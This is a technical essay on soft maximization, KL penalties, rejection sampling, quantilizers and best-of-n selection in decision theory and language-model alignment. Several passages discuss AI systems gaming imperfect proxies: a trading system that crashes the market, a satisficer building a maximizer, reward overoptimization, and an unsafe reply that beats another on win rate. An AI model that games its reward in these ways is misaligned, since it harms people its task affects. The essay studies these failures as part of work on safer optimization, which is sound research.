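Rejection sampling, which John von Neumann introduced in 1951, runs the argument in that more natural direction. The agent draws an action from the base policy, evaluates its utility, and accepts it with probability

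$$e^{\alpha\,(U(a)-U^*)}$$

If the agent rejects the action, it draws again. The target $U^*$ must be at least as high as the best available utility. The probability of drawing and accepting an action is then proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{\alpha U(a)}$, so accepted actions follow the tilted policy exactly.

The agent never calculates the divergence, the free energy or $Z_\alpha$, and it doesn't need a list of the available actions. It can also examine many draws at once, because it accepts or rejects each one independently. Ortega and colleagues avoid the regress this way, because the agent achieves the best trade-off without solving for it.

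In the four-action example, let $U^*$ be 3, the utility of D. At $\alpha = 1$ the agent accepts A about 5% of the time, B 14%, C 37% and D always. Weighting these by the base probabilities gives an overall acceptance rate of 10.5%, or about 9.5 draws per decision. In general, the acceptance rate is $Z_\alpha/e^{\alpha U^*}$, so the expected number of draws is

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \;=\; \frac{e^{\alpha U^*}}{Z_\alpha}$$

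Taking the logarithm and using $\log Z_\alpha = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[U] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\alpha\,\|\,\pi_0)$ gives

$$\log \mathbb{E}[N] \;=\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\alpha\,\|\,\pi_0) \;+\; \alpha\,\big(U^*-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[U]\big)$$

| $\alpha$ | Expected draws | Logarithm of expected draws | KL divergence (nats) | $\alpha\,(U^*-\mathbb{E}[U])$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
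| 1 | 9.5 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 36 | 3.59 | 1.80 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 66 | 4.20 | 3.05 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 94 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 0.29 |
| $\infty$ | 100 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 0 |

When $U^*$ equals the highest utility, the expected number of draws is the factor by which the best action's probability has risen. At $\alpha = 1$, the probability of D rises from 1% to 9.5%, so the agent needs about 9.5 draws on average. As $\alpha$ grows, the expected number levels off at 100, because an agent that accepts only D has to keep drawing until the base policy produces it. The divergence is less than a fifth of the logarithm of the expected number of draws at $\alpha = 1$, and equals that logarithm only in the limit.

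Braun and Ortega state that the average number of draws grows exponentially with $\alpha$. Their approximation, $e^{\alpha(U^*-U_{\max})}/\pi_0(a_{\max})$, does so only when the target is above the maximum. With $U^* = 4$ in the example, the agent needs about 26 draws at $\alpha = 1$, 1,300 at $\alpha = 3$ and 14,000 at $\alpha = 5$. The policies are the same as before, so the extra draws come entirely from setting the target too high. An agent that doesn't know the best possible utility may have to set it too high anyway, because a target that is too low distorts the policy. With $U^* = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, the agent would accept C and D every time they were drawn, and would choose D 3.7% of the time instead of 9.5%.

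Ortega and colleagues simulated the method with a million options, a uniform base policy, and utilities equal to the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. The number of draws rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 50$, the formula gives about 100 draws for an expected utility of about 0.98, while finding the best option for certain takes a million evaluations. With a billion options and the same spread of utilities, the agent would still need only about 100 draws.

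The algorithm fits the idea of interrupted deliberation less well. A rejection sampler stops when it accepts a sample, not when its resources run out, and the number of draws varies from one decision to the next. At $\alpha = 3$ it needs 66 draws on average, but an agent cut off after 66 will have accepted nothing 37% of the time. To be 95% sure of an acceptance, the agent must be allowed 198 draws. Something must also set $\alpha$ beforehand, and an agent that tried to choose the best $\alpha$ for its resources would again have to reason about its own reasoning.

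### Divergence and computation

*Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* uses KL divergence as a proxy for any resource measure, on the grounds that the use of every resource must increase with the amount of information processed. That premise does not hold for computation in general.

Checking all four actions in the example takes four evaluations. The agent can then calculate the tilted policy for any $\alpha$ and sample from it, so a departure of 0.43 nats takes as many evaluations as one of 4.61 nats. The rejection sampler needs 66 draws at $\alpha = 3$ because it evaluates the same four actions repeatedly.

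A rule that takes little computation can move a policy far from the base policy. An agent that always takes the last action on its list picks the same action every time without evaluating any of them. A program that replies to every prompt with the same sentence also does almost no computation, but if a language model would produce that sentence once in $10^{20}$ attempts, the program's divergence from the model is 46 nats.

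A long computation can also change a policy very little. Suppose a chess player would play one move 99% of the time, and an hour of analysis confirms that it is the best. Always playing that move departs from the base policy by only 0.01 nats.

The work also depends on the method. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) illustrates this with two ways of searching. Finding one target in a list of 1,024 items takes about 512 checks on average if the items are checked in order. If the list is sorted, repeatedly comparing the target with the middle remaining item and discarding half the list takes 10 comparisons. Drawing items at random with replacement takes 1,024 draws on average. If every item starts out equally likely, the divergence is 10 bits (about 6.93 nats) in all three cases.

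### Large, unstructured choice sets

Ortega and colleagues can reply that they intend the theory for choice sets, like the heap of straws, that are too large to enumerate and have no structure, such as a sorted order, that would speed up the search. They also treat advance knowledge of good options as part of the base policy. If the agent already knows the best option, its base policy proposes that option every time and one draw is enough. The rule that always picks D, which takes little computation, would then involve no departure from the base policy.

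This reply deals with the counterexamples, but it requires the base policy to include everything the agent can work out with little computation, not just what the agent did before. In language model training, developers choose the reference model for other reasons, and who bears the processing cost of departing from it is a separate question.

Even when the agent can only sample, the number of draws depends on the largest ratio of new to old probability, not on KL divergence. Goc and Flamich (2024) prove in *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers* that the average number of draws is at least this ratio for any procedure that draws from the old distribution, uses the draws so far to decide when to stop, and returns its last draw as an exact sample from the new one. Rejection sampling meets this bound when $U^*$ equals the highest utility, so the figures of 9.5 and 66 are the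 best any such procedure can achieve.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) reaches a similar result for language model training with a KL penalty. In the proof, one hidden answer earns a high reward, and the base model rarely produces it. An algorithm that learns about answers only by sampling them can either draw from the base model until the answer turns up, which takes roughly as many draws as the largest probability ratio, or search the model's parameters by brute force, which takes exponentially many queries in the number of dimensions. The bound doesn't apply to an algorithm that collects rewards for a sizable share of all possible answers. Under further assumptions about the model's structure, the paper shows that exploring token by token can take far less computation.

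KL divergence is an average of log ratios, so it can be small even when the largest ratio is huge. Suppose an agent has two actions, with utilities 0 and 1, and its base policy takes the better one once in a million times. At $\alpha \approx 9.2$, the tilted policy takes the better action 1% of the time. The divergence is only 0.08 nats, but the agent needs 10,000 draws per decision on average. By Goc and Flamich's result, it can't do better without some other way of finding actions.

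Exact sampling takes many draws in this case, but the base policy is already within one percentage point of the tilted policy, so an agent that tolerates that much error can keep its first draw. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) studies how many draws are enough when the result may differ from the desired distribution by up to $\varepsilon$, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, $\exp(D_{\mathrm{KL}}/\varepsilon)$ draws always suffice, and some pairs of distributions require about that many. KL divergence therefore gives a worst-case guarantee for approximate sampling, but halving the permitted error roughly squares this number of draws.

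The KL divergence more closely tracks the effort of estimating an average. Importance sampling estimates averages under a new distribution by reweighting draws from an old one. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that this takes about $\exp(D_{\mathrm{KL}})$ draws in fairly general conditions, and applies the result to exponentially tilted distributions. But *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that averaging the logarithm of the weights understates the effect of rare, large weights, and that the mean squared error can be infinite even when the divergence is finite.

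KL divergence is most clearly interpreted as a description length. *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing* (2020) uses it as a cost of planning and interprets it as the minimum number of bits needed to represent a new plan using an old one. In Goc and Flamich's setting, two people share the same random list of draws from the base policy, and one tells the other which draw to accept. Under any encoding, the message averages at least $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ bits, and a variant of rejection sampling comes within a logarithmic margin of that minimum. The message length does not measure search time, since ten bits can identify one of 1,024 items however long it took to find.

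### Cost as reduction of uncertainty

Gottwald and Braun offer a more general account that doesn't start from KL divergence. They assume only that making a decision reduces uncertainty and uses resources, such as time, comparisons, simulated outcomes or random samples.

Their basic step, an elementary computation, moves some probability from a less likely option to a more likely one. This is the reverse of a transfer in welfare economics in which a richer person gives money to a poorer one. When the base policy isn't uniform, the step moves probability from an option with a lower ratio of probability to base probability to one with a higher ratio. They define a cost function as any measure that is zero at the base policy and rises with every elementary computation. KL divergence is one of many such measures.

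Cost functions can disagree about which of two policies is more costly. For example, an agent that starts with three equally likely options might end up with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, or 40%, 40% and 20%. Elementary computations can't turn either policy into the other, so some cost functions assign a higher cost to the first and others to the second.

KL divergence is additive, meaning that when an agent splits a decision into stages, the costs of the stages sum exactly to the cost of the whole decision. Gottwald and Braun prove that every cost function with this property is proportional to KL divergence. For a broad class of other cost functions, the cost of deciding in one step is at least the total cost of the stages, so a better search strategy can save resources. They therefore suggest that KL divergence might represent the minimum processing cost, which no change of strategy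 can remove. The sorted list fits this suggestion, since its 10 comparisons match the 10 bits of divergence. Gottwald and Braun leave open under what conditions every cost function splits into a multiple of KL divergence and a nonnegative remainder.

If that suggestion is right, KL divergence is a lower bound on the cost of changing a policy, and most agents' costs will be higher. The bound is infinite when the new policy uses an action that the base policy never takes. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) illustrates this problem and proposes a different measure. An infinite cost makes sense for an agent that can only draw from its base policy, because it would never find the action, but not for an agent that can look elsewhere. Gottwald and Braun's account doesn't explain the cost of the chess player's hour of analysis either, since all their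 cost functions depend only on the starting and final policies, and the analysis barely changes the policy.

They do support part of the proxy claim. Along the path of tilted policies, raising $\alpha$ increases every cost function in their sense, so KL divergence and any other cost always rise together. But an agent with a different cost function would generally not follow that path. In a three-option example, they plot the best policies under KL divergence and two other measures. All three paths run from the same base policy to the same best action but pass through different policies. The exponential form of the tilted policy therefore depends on using KL divergence specifically, and a cost that merely rises with it would not produce the same behavior.

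## Soft maximization compared with satisficing

Ortega and colleagues describe an agent that inspects options until it finds one that is "satisficing". They point out that an agent can tell whether an option is good enough by looking at that option alone, but must compare it with all the others to know that it is the best. Their rejection sampler resembles Simon's satisficer in that it never compares options, but it responds to utility quite differently.

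### Acceptance with and without a threshold

A satisficer with aspiration level $\tau$ can also draw options from the base policy, accepting an option exactly when its utility is at least $\tau$. Its choices follow the filtered policy, the base policy conditioned on passing this test, so any two passing options keep their base odds. The rejection sampler's acceptance probability, $e^{\alpha(U(a)-U^*)}$, instead rises with utility up to $U^*$. Ortega and colleagues also call $U^*$ an aspiration level, but they typically set it to the highest utility attainable in principle, so only an option with that utility is certain to be accepted. Simon's satisficer saves effort by using a lower aspiration level.

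In the four-action example, a satisficer with an aspiration level of 2 takes C 90% of the time and D 10%, for an expected utility of 2.1. A soft maximizer at $\alpha = 2$ has the same expected utility, but it takes D 36% of the time and A or B 20% of the time. The satisficer needs fewer draws on average, 10 against 36, but its KL divergence is larger, at 2.30 nats against 1.80. The theory measures processing by KL divergence, so by that measure the satisficer does more processing.

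The difference grows when a much better option exists. Suppose a fifth action, E, has a utility of 10 and a base probability of one in 10,000. The satisficer takes E about 0.1% of the time, because it treats E like any other action that meets its threshold. The soft maximizer at $\alpha = 2$ takes E 99.98% of the time. It has no threshold above which higher utility stops mattering, unless the utility function is itself pass-or-fail, in which case the two notions coincide.

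### The ε-optimality theorem

Braun and Ortega relate their agent to a simple model of bounded rationality called ε-optimality. An ε-optimal decision-maker is content with any action whose expected utility is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, so it is a satisficer with an aspiration level of $U_{\max} - \varepsilon$. Their theorem says how close the tilted policy comes to the maximum. If $a^*$ is the best action, then

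$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[U] \;\ge\; U_{\max} \;-\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{1}{\pi_0(a^*)}$$

The proof takes two steps. The certainty-equivalent $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log Z_\alpha$ equals expected utility minus a KL penalty that is never negative, so expected utility is at least $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log Z_\alpha$. And $Z_\alpha$ is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least as large as the term for the best action alone:

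$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[U] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\log Z_\alpha \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\!\big(\pi_0(a^*)\,e^{\alpha U_{\max}}\big) \;=\; U_{\max} + \frac{1}{\alpha}\log \pi_0(a^*)$$

With $M$ equally likely actions, the shortfall is at most $(\log M)/\alpha$. This bound is often loose. In Ortega and colleagues' simulation with a million options, the bound is 0.28 at $\alpha = 50$, but the actual shortfall is about 0.02.

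For a language model, the single best answer may have a base probability of $10^{-20}$, and the theorem then allows a shortfall of 4.6 units of utility at $\alpha = 10$. The same proof gives a more useful bound for a set of good answers. If the base policy gives probability $p$ to answers with a utility of at least $u$, the tilted policy's expected utility is at least $u - \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{1}{p}$. With $p = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 10$, the expected utility is at most 0.69 below $u$.

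The theorem bounds the average shortfall, not the shortfall of each draw. Braun and Ortega nevertheless state in a corollary that once $\alpha$ is high enough, "any decision taken yields a utility within epsilon of the optimum". This is false as worded, because at any finite $\alpha$ the tilted policy can still take every action that the base policy can. At $\alpha = 3$ in the four-action example, the average shortfall is 0.38, well within the theorem's bound of 1.54. But about 4% of draws produce A or B, which fall short by 3 and 2 respectively.

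A bound on single draws must allow some of them to fall short. Actions more than $t$ below the maximum contribute at most $e^{\alpha(U_{\max}-t)}$ to $Z_\alpha$, and $a^*$ alone contributes $\pi_0(a^*)\,e^{\alpha U_{\max}}$. The probability of falling short by more than $t$ is therefore at most $e^{-\alpha t}/\pi_0(a^*)$. This bound equals 1% when $t$ exceeds the theorem's $\varepsilon$ by $(\ln 100)/\alpha$, or about $4.6/\alpha$.

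Braun and Ortega prove a tighter result for a uniform base policy and utilities that differ by at least one unit, as ranks do. The agent then takes the best action with probability at least $1 - e^{-\alpha}$, which is 95% at $\alpha = 3$, and the average shortfall is at most $e^{-\alpha}(U_{\max} - U_{\min})$. They also show that the original bound still holds, with $a^*$ replaced by the best remaining action, if an opponent deletes some of the actions after the agent has fixed its policy. A satisficer has no such guarantee, because the opponent might delete every action that meets the satisficer's threshold.

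A soft maximizer is still not indifferent among nearly optimal actions. If two actions differ in utility by the theorem's $\varepsilon$, it multiplies the prior odds of the better one by $e^{\alpha\varepsilon} = 1/\pi_0(a^*)$, which is 100 in the example. The theorem shows that a soft maximizer performs almost as well as a maximizer on average, but this does not make it a satisficer, which would accept any action that is good enough.

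### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a formal version of satisficing for AI systems whose utility function may omit something important. A $q$-quantilizer ranks actions by utility and samples from the base policy restricted to the top fraction $q$ of its probability. If an action straddles the cutoff, only the part of its probability above the cutoff counts. In the four-action example, the top tenth of the base policy consists of C and D, so a 0.1-quantilizer behaves exactly like the satisficer with an aspiration level of 2.

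The quantilizer sets its threshold by rank within the base policy instead of at a fixed level of utility. Some actions therefore always meet the threshold, and rescaling the utilities doesn't change the quantilizer's behavior, whereas a soft maximizer's behavior depends on the product $\alpha U$.

Restricting the base policy to a fraction $q$ of its probability and rescaling multiplies the surviving probabilities by at most $1/q$. So for every action,

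$$\pi_q(a) \;\le\; \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}$$

Let $c(a)$ be any nonnegative cost, including one that nobody has thought of. Multiplying both sides of $\pi_q(a) \le \pi_0(a)/q$ by $c(a)$ and summing over actions gives $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]/q$. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times, as MIRI explains in *New paper* (2015), its announcement of Taylor's work.

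No policy with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility than the quantilizer. If a policy made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under $\pi_0$, a cost function that penalized only that action would break the guarantee. Each action's probability can therefore be at most $\pi_0(a)/q$. To maximize expected utility within these limits, an agent gives each action its maximum probability, starting with the highest utility and working down until the probabilities sum to one, and the resulting policy is the quantilizer.

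MIRI also discusses the standard worry that a satisficer, which only aims to reach a set level, might build a maximizer because a maximizer would very likely reach that level. A quantilizer builds one at most $1/q$ times as often as the base policy would, so the risk is small if the base policy almost never does.

The guarantee weakens when an agent quantilizes repeatedly. If it quantilizes two successive decisions separately with $q = 0.1$, a particular pair of actions can become 100 times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI reports that quantilizers do poorly in such repeated games, and also when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

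Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, treats the utility as a proxy $U$ with error $X$, so that true utility is $V = U - X$. If the proxy never underestimates, and its average error under the base policy is at most $k$, the quantilizer's expected true utility is at least $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[U] - k/q$. This guarantee fails when underestimates can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the proxy overrates one action by 100 and underrates another by 100, and the base policy takes each 1% of the time, so the average error is zero. A 0.1-quantilizer that keeps the overrated action and drops the underrated one can have an average error of 10. Carey proves that when underestimates are unlimited, either imitating the base policy or fully maximizing the proxy has the best guarantee, and that if overestimates are unlimited too, only imitation has any guarantee.

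Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. In a pinball game, for example, the proxy was the game's score, and the true utility subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can score forever. In all three tasks, agents trained by reinforcement learning on the proxy did well on it but badly on true utility. Quantilizers, which imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better on true utility than those agents in every task. Imitating all the demonstrations worked somewhat better than quantilization on two tasks, including pinball, the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. On the third task, with a hopping robot, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did substantially better than imitation.

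### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling is a simpler way to select good answers. The system draws $n$ answers from the base policy, scores them and returns the one with the highest reward. It fits the idea of an agent that runs out of resources better than Ortega and colleagues' rejection sampler, because it uses a fixed number of draws and always has an answer to return.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive its exact probabilities. Let $F(a)$ be the probability that a base draw is no better than $a$, and $F^-(a)$ the probability that it is strictly worse. If no two answers tie, best-of-$n$ returns $a$ with probability

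$$\pi^{(n)}(a) \;=\; F(a)^n - F^-(a)^n$$

The difference between the two powers is the product of $F(a) - F^-(a)$, which equals $\pi_0(a)$, and a sum of $n$ terms that are each at most 1. Best-of-$n$ therefore makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely as it is under $\pi_0$, so it has the same cost guarantee as a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence of best-of-$n$ from the base policy is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which many papers had given as its exact value. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable that the $n$ draws rarely include the same answer twice, as is common for long texts.

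Soft best-of-$n$ sampling softens the final choice. The system draws $n$ answers as before, but picks among them at random with probabilities proportional to $e^{\alpha U}$. At $\alpha = 0$ this returns an ordinary base draw, and as $\alpha \to \infty$ it becomes best-of-$n$. If instead $\alpha$ stays fixed and $n$ grows, it approaches the tilted policy. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that for rewards between 0 and 1, the tilted policy's divergence from the soft best-of-$n$ policy is at most

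$$\frac{1}{n}\,\sinh^2\!\Big(\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big)$$

By this bound, 14 draws are enough to bring the divergence below 0.1 nats at $\alpha = 2$, but $\alpha = 10$ takes about 55,000. Soft best-of-$n$ also never makes an answer more than $n$ times as likely as it is under $\pi_0$, however large $\alpha$ is, because each of the $n$ draws has probability $\pi_0(a)$ of being that answer.

### The rules at equal divergence

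To compare the rules, suppose that utility follows a standard normal distribution under the base policy and that each rule may use 2 nats.

Multiplying a standard normal density by $e^{\alpha u}$ shifts it upward by $\alpha$ without changing its shape. The tilted policy has a mean of $\alpha$ and a divergence of $\alpha^2/2$, so 2 nats corresponds to $\alpha = 2$. For best-of-$n$, the formula gives 1.997 nats at $n = 19$. A quantilizer's divergence is $\log(1/q)$, so at 2 nats it samples from the top $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, of the base policy.

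| Rule | Mean utility | Largest probability ratio | Chance of utility below 0 | Chance of utility above 3 | Chance of utility above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.13% | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Tilted policy, $\alpha = 2$ | 2.00 | No limit | 2.3% | 16% | 1 in 740 |
| Best-of-19 | 1.84 | 19 | 0.0002% | 2.5% | 1 in 180,000 |
| Quantilizer, top 13.5% | 1.61 | 7.4 | 0 | 1.0% | 1 in 470,000 |

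The tilted policy has the highest mean utility because no policy with the same divergence can do better. Its high mean comes partly from answers far in the upper tail, but it still returns a below-average answer about once in 44 draws. The quantilizer never returns a below-average answer. Its mean utility is 0.39 lower, but it tightly limits how much more often anything unusual can happen.

A limit on divergence is a much weaker safeguard than a limit on the probability ratio. If the base policy causes some event once in a million times, a policy within 2 nats of the base policy can cause it about 18% of the time, while the quantilizer in the table can cause it at most 7.4 times in a million. How close the tilted policy comes to 18% depends on how much utility the event appears to have.

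*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for any distribution of rewards, the gain from tilting is exactly $1/\alpha$ times the sum of the KL divergences from base to tilted and from tilted to base. In the normal case both divergences are 2 nats, so the gain is $\frac{1}{2}(2 + 2) = 2$. The researchers also estimated the best achievable trade-off for two language models, one writing summaries and the other answering prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. Best-of-$n$ came close to this trade-off at every divergence they tested, though at the high end it needed nearly 10,000 draws per prompt.

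The gap can be larger when there are few possible answers. In a three-answer example from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, best-of-$n$ stays visibly below the best trade-off until $n$ reaches about 50, while adjusting $\alpha$ can keep the soft version close to it.

### Tilting by rank

Soft maximization can also have a limit on its probability ratio if it uses ranks instead of raw rewards. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025), or QRPO, the reward for an answer is the fraction of base-policy answers that score no higher. An answer better than 90% of the base model's answers gets 0.9. When ties are rare, this quantile is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the base policy, whatever the original rewards looked like. The normalizing total then has a simple form:

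$$Z_\alpha \;=\; \int_0^1 e^{\alpha u}\,du \;=\; \frac{e^\alpha - 1}{\alpha}$$

The best possible answer has a quantile of 1, so the largest factor by which tilting can multiply a base probability is

$$\frac{e^\alpha}{Z_\alpha} \;=\; \frac{\alpha}{1 - e^{-\alpha}}$$

At $\alpha = 10$, the top-ranked answer becomes almost exactly 10 times as likely. An answer with a very high raw reward gains no more than any other answer at the top of the ranking. For large $\alpha$, the policy closely resembles best-of-$n$ with $n = \alpha$, and its divergence is close to $\log\alpha - 1$. The divergence reaches 2 nats at $\alpha \approx 20$, where no answer can become more than about 20 times as likely.

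This is still soft maximization, because a higher rank always makes an answer more likely. Matrenok and colleagues used ranks for a different reason. Ranks gave them the exact value of $Z_\alpha$, which let them train a model on individually scored answers instead of pairs. They calculate that estimating $Z_\alpha$ reasonably well at $\beta = 0.1$ would take about $10^{40}$ samples if rewards followed a standard normal distribution. Their method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average pass rate on LeetCode programming problems from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO, so ranking didn't prevent strong results there. They also allow further transformations of the quantile, which can change the limit on the ratio.

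Ranks don't show how much better one answer is than another. The average quantile is the policy's win rate against the base policy, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that win rates can mislead. For example, a reply that opens with a refusal and then gives malicious instructions may beat one that gives them outright, although both are unsafe.

### Mild optimization

Mild optimization refers to designs that improve on ordinary behavior without looking for the best possible action. The argument for them starts from the difficulty of writing down everything that matters. MIRI's example is a system that must make money on the stock market and whose utility function doesn't penalize causing a crash. A maximizer will cause one if that makes more money. If people almost never take such actions, a system that samples from the best of what people do will rarely take them either, and its designers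 don't need to list the dangers in advance.

Work on language models supports the concern about strong selection. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that with an imperfect reward model, best-of-$n$ eventually gives worse answers as $n$ grows. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with $n$ and then fell, even as the reward model's scores kept rising. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, find that choosing softly among the $n$ answers reduces this problem, especially when the reward model is poor. Milder selection does not fully solve the problem, because thresholds also fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed.

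The protection also weakens in proportion to how strongly the quantilizer selects. If the base policy causes a catastrophe once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ causes one at most once in a thousand. But if a task needs an idea that the base policy produces once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer needs a $q$ of about one in a billion to find it reliably, and the guarantee then rules nothing out. Mild optimization therefore suits tasks that the base policy already sometimes does well.

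A practical objection is that people who use a mild optimizer will be tempted to optimize a little more. In the normal example, a 0.1-quantilizer has a mean utility of 1.75. Halving $q$ raises the mean by 0.31, and the next two halvings add 0.28 and 0.25. Each halving brings a visible gain, while the worst-case harm it doubles may never have been noticeable. No step is clearly the one to refuse, and a competitor who takes one more gets better results. After ten halvings, the mean is 3.96 and the limit on harm has grown about a thousandfold.

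One response is to choose the strength of optimization based on evidence about the proxy's accuracy instead of the results that optimization brings. Huang and colleagues offer a partial version of this for language models. Their alternative to best-of-$n$ penalizes the $\chi^2$ divergence from the base policy, which weights large probability ratios more heavily than KL divergence does. The resulting policy gives no probability to answers below a reward cutoff, and above it multiplies base probabilities by a factor that rises linearly with reward instead of exponentially. They prove that extra draws do not make its answers worse, so a user with more computing power cannot overoptimize by accident, though the user can still weaken the penalty on purpose.

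## The same formula read as Bayesian updating and as caution against an adversary

Ortega and colleagues interpret the KL term as a penalty on deliberation. The tilted policy also solves the problems of updating a distribution on new evidence and acting well when an opponent can tamper with the rewards, neither of which involves computation.

### The tilted policy as a posterior

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and rescales the products to sum to one. The tilted policy has the same form, with $\pi_0$ as the prior and $e^{\alpha U}$ as the likelihood.

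To turn $e^{\alpha U}$ into a proper probability, subtract the highest utility from every utility, which doesn't change the policy. Then define an event $O$, conventionally called "optimality", by

$$p(O \mid a) \;=\; e^{\alpha\,(U(a)-U_{\max})}$$

Bayes' rule gives $p(a \mid O) = \pi_0(a)\,p(O \mid a)/p(O) = \pi_\alpha(a)$. The likelihood $p(O \mid a)$ is also the probability that the rejection sampler accepts $a$ when the sampler's target equals the highest utility. The tilted policy is therefore the base policy conditioned on passing a random test that better actions pass more often.

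Here $\alpha$ measures the strength of the evidence. In the four-action example, learning that $O$ occurred favors D over A by a factor of 20 at $\alpha = 1$ and 8,100 at $\alpha = 3$. Likelihoods of independent observations multiply, so three observations at $\alpha = 1$ have the same effect as one at $\alpha = 3$. In Bayesian terms, developers who reset the reference model and train again on the same reward are counting one piece of evidence several times. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly describes how weakening the KL penalty turns a modest update into one that takes the observation as close to absolute truth.

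### Fine-tuning as inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) uses this interpretation to explain why RLHF needs a penalty. Without one, the optimal language model puts all its probability on the highest-reward text, which the paper calls distribution collapse. Better rewards or better exploration would not prevent this, because the collapsed model is the correct solution to the problem as posed. The paper cites work on translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation in which reward maximization made text less fluent and less varied.

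The penalty turns training into variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior by searching for the closest distribution within a manageable family. A policy's free energy is below the maximum by its KL divergence from the posterior $\pi_\alpha$, divided by $\alpha$, so maximizing free energy brings the policy as close as possible to the posterior. Training also raises $\alpha\,(F_\alpha[\pi] - U_{\max})$, which is a lower bound on $\log p(O)$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for an agent's whole trajectory instead of a single answer.

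Korbak and colleagues value this view mainly because it separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. Training can then fail because the target is wrong or because the policy approximates it poorly. The target can also be defined without an exponential. For a chatbot that must never curse, they suggest the base model conditioned on not cursing, which is a filtered policy. A system can sample from this target without reinforcement learning by discarding unacceptable answers and sampling again.

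They also argue that RLHF succeeds because it fits a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward. Reward maximization alone leads to collapse, while generative distributional control, which fits a target distribution without maximizing reward, gives results comparable to RLHF. This is good evidence that reward maximization is unnecessary, but weaker evidence for the exponential target in particular, because other penalties, such as the $\chi^2$ penalty of Huang and colleagues, also keep a policy from collapsing.

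People disagree about whether collapse is bad in itself. In the comments on the forum version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, one reader argued that a model should usually give the answer that looks best, and that anyone who wants variety should include it in the reward. This reader called staying close to web text "more of a hack", useful mainly for maintaining exploration and for changing the policy slowly enough that the reward model stays accurate. Another replied that staying close to existing data is a principled aim for a model meant to predict the world. Whether it makes sense to treat the base policy as a prior thus depends partly on what the model is for.

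Korbak and colleagues concede that their account does not explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF training. The tilted policy does show this relationship when rewards are normally distributed under the base policy, as in the earlier normal example, where its mean reward is $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. But that calculation uses only the policy's exponential form and would be the same under any interpretation.

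### Supervised and in-context learning

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) extends the Bayesian view to two other methods, in-context learning and supervised fine-tuning. In in-context learning, a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. The ideal predictor considers every task that could have produced the examples and weights each by its posterior probability. Supervised fine-tuning on answers drawn from that predictor would train a model to imitate it.

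Fan connects this to KL-penalized training through reward-weighted fine-tuning. Developers sample answers from the base model, weight each by $e^{\alpha U}$, and train the model to imitate the weighted sample. With enough samples and a flexible enough model, the result is the tilted policy. The effective sample size falls quickly as $\alpha$ rises, because most of the weight goes to a few answers. In the four-action example, 1,000 draws have an effective sample size, by the usual measure, of about 400 at $\alpha = 1$ and 22 at $\alpha = 3$. Fan uses this to explain why developers often begin with ordinary supervised training, which makes high-reward answers more common before the weighting starts.

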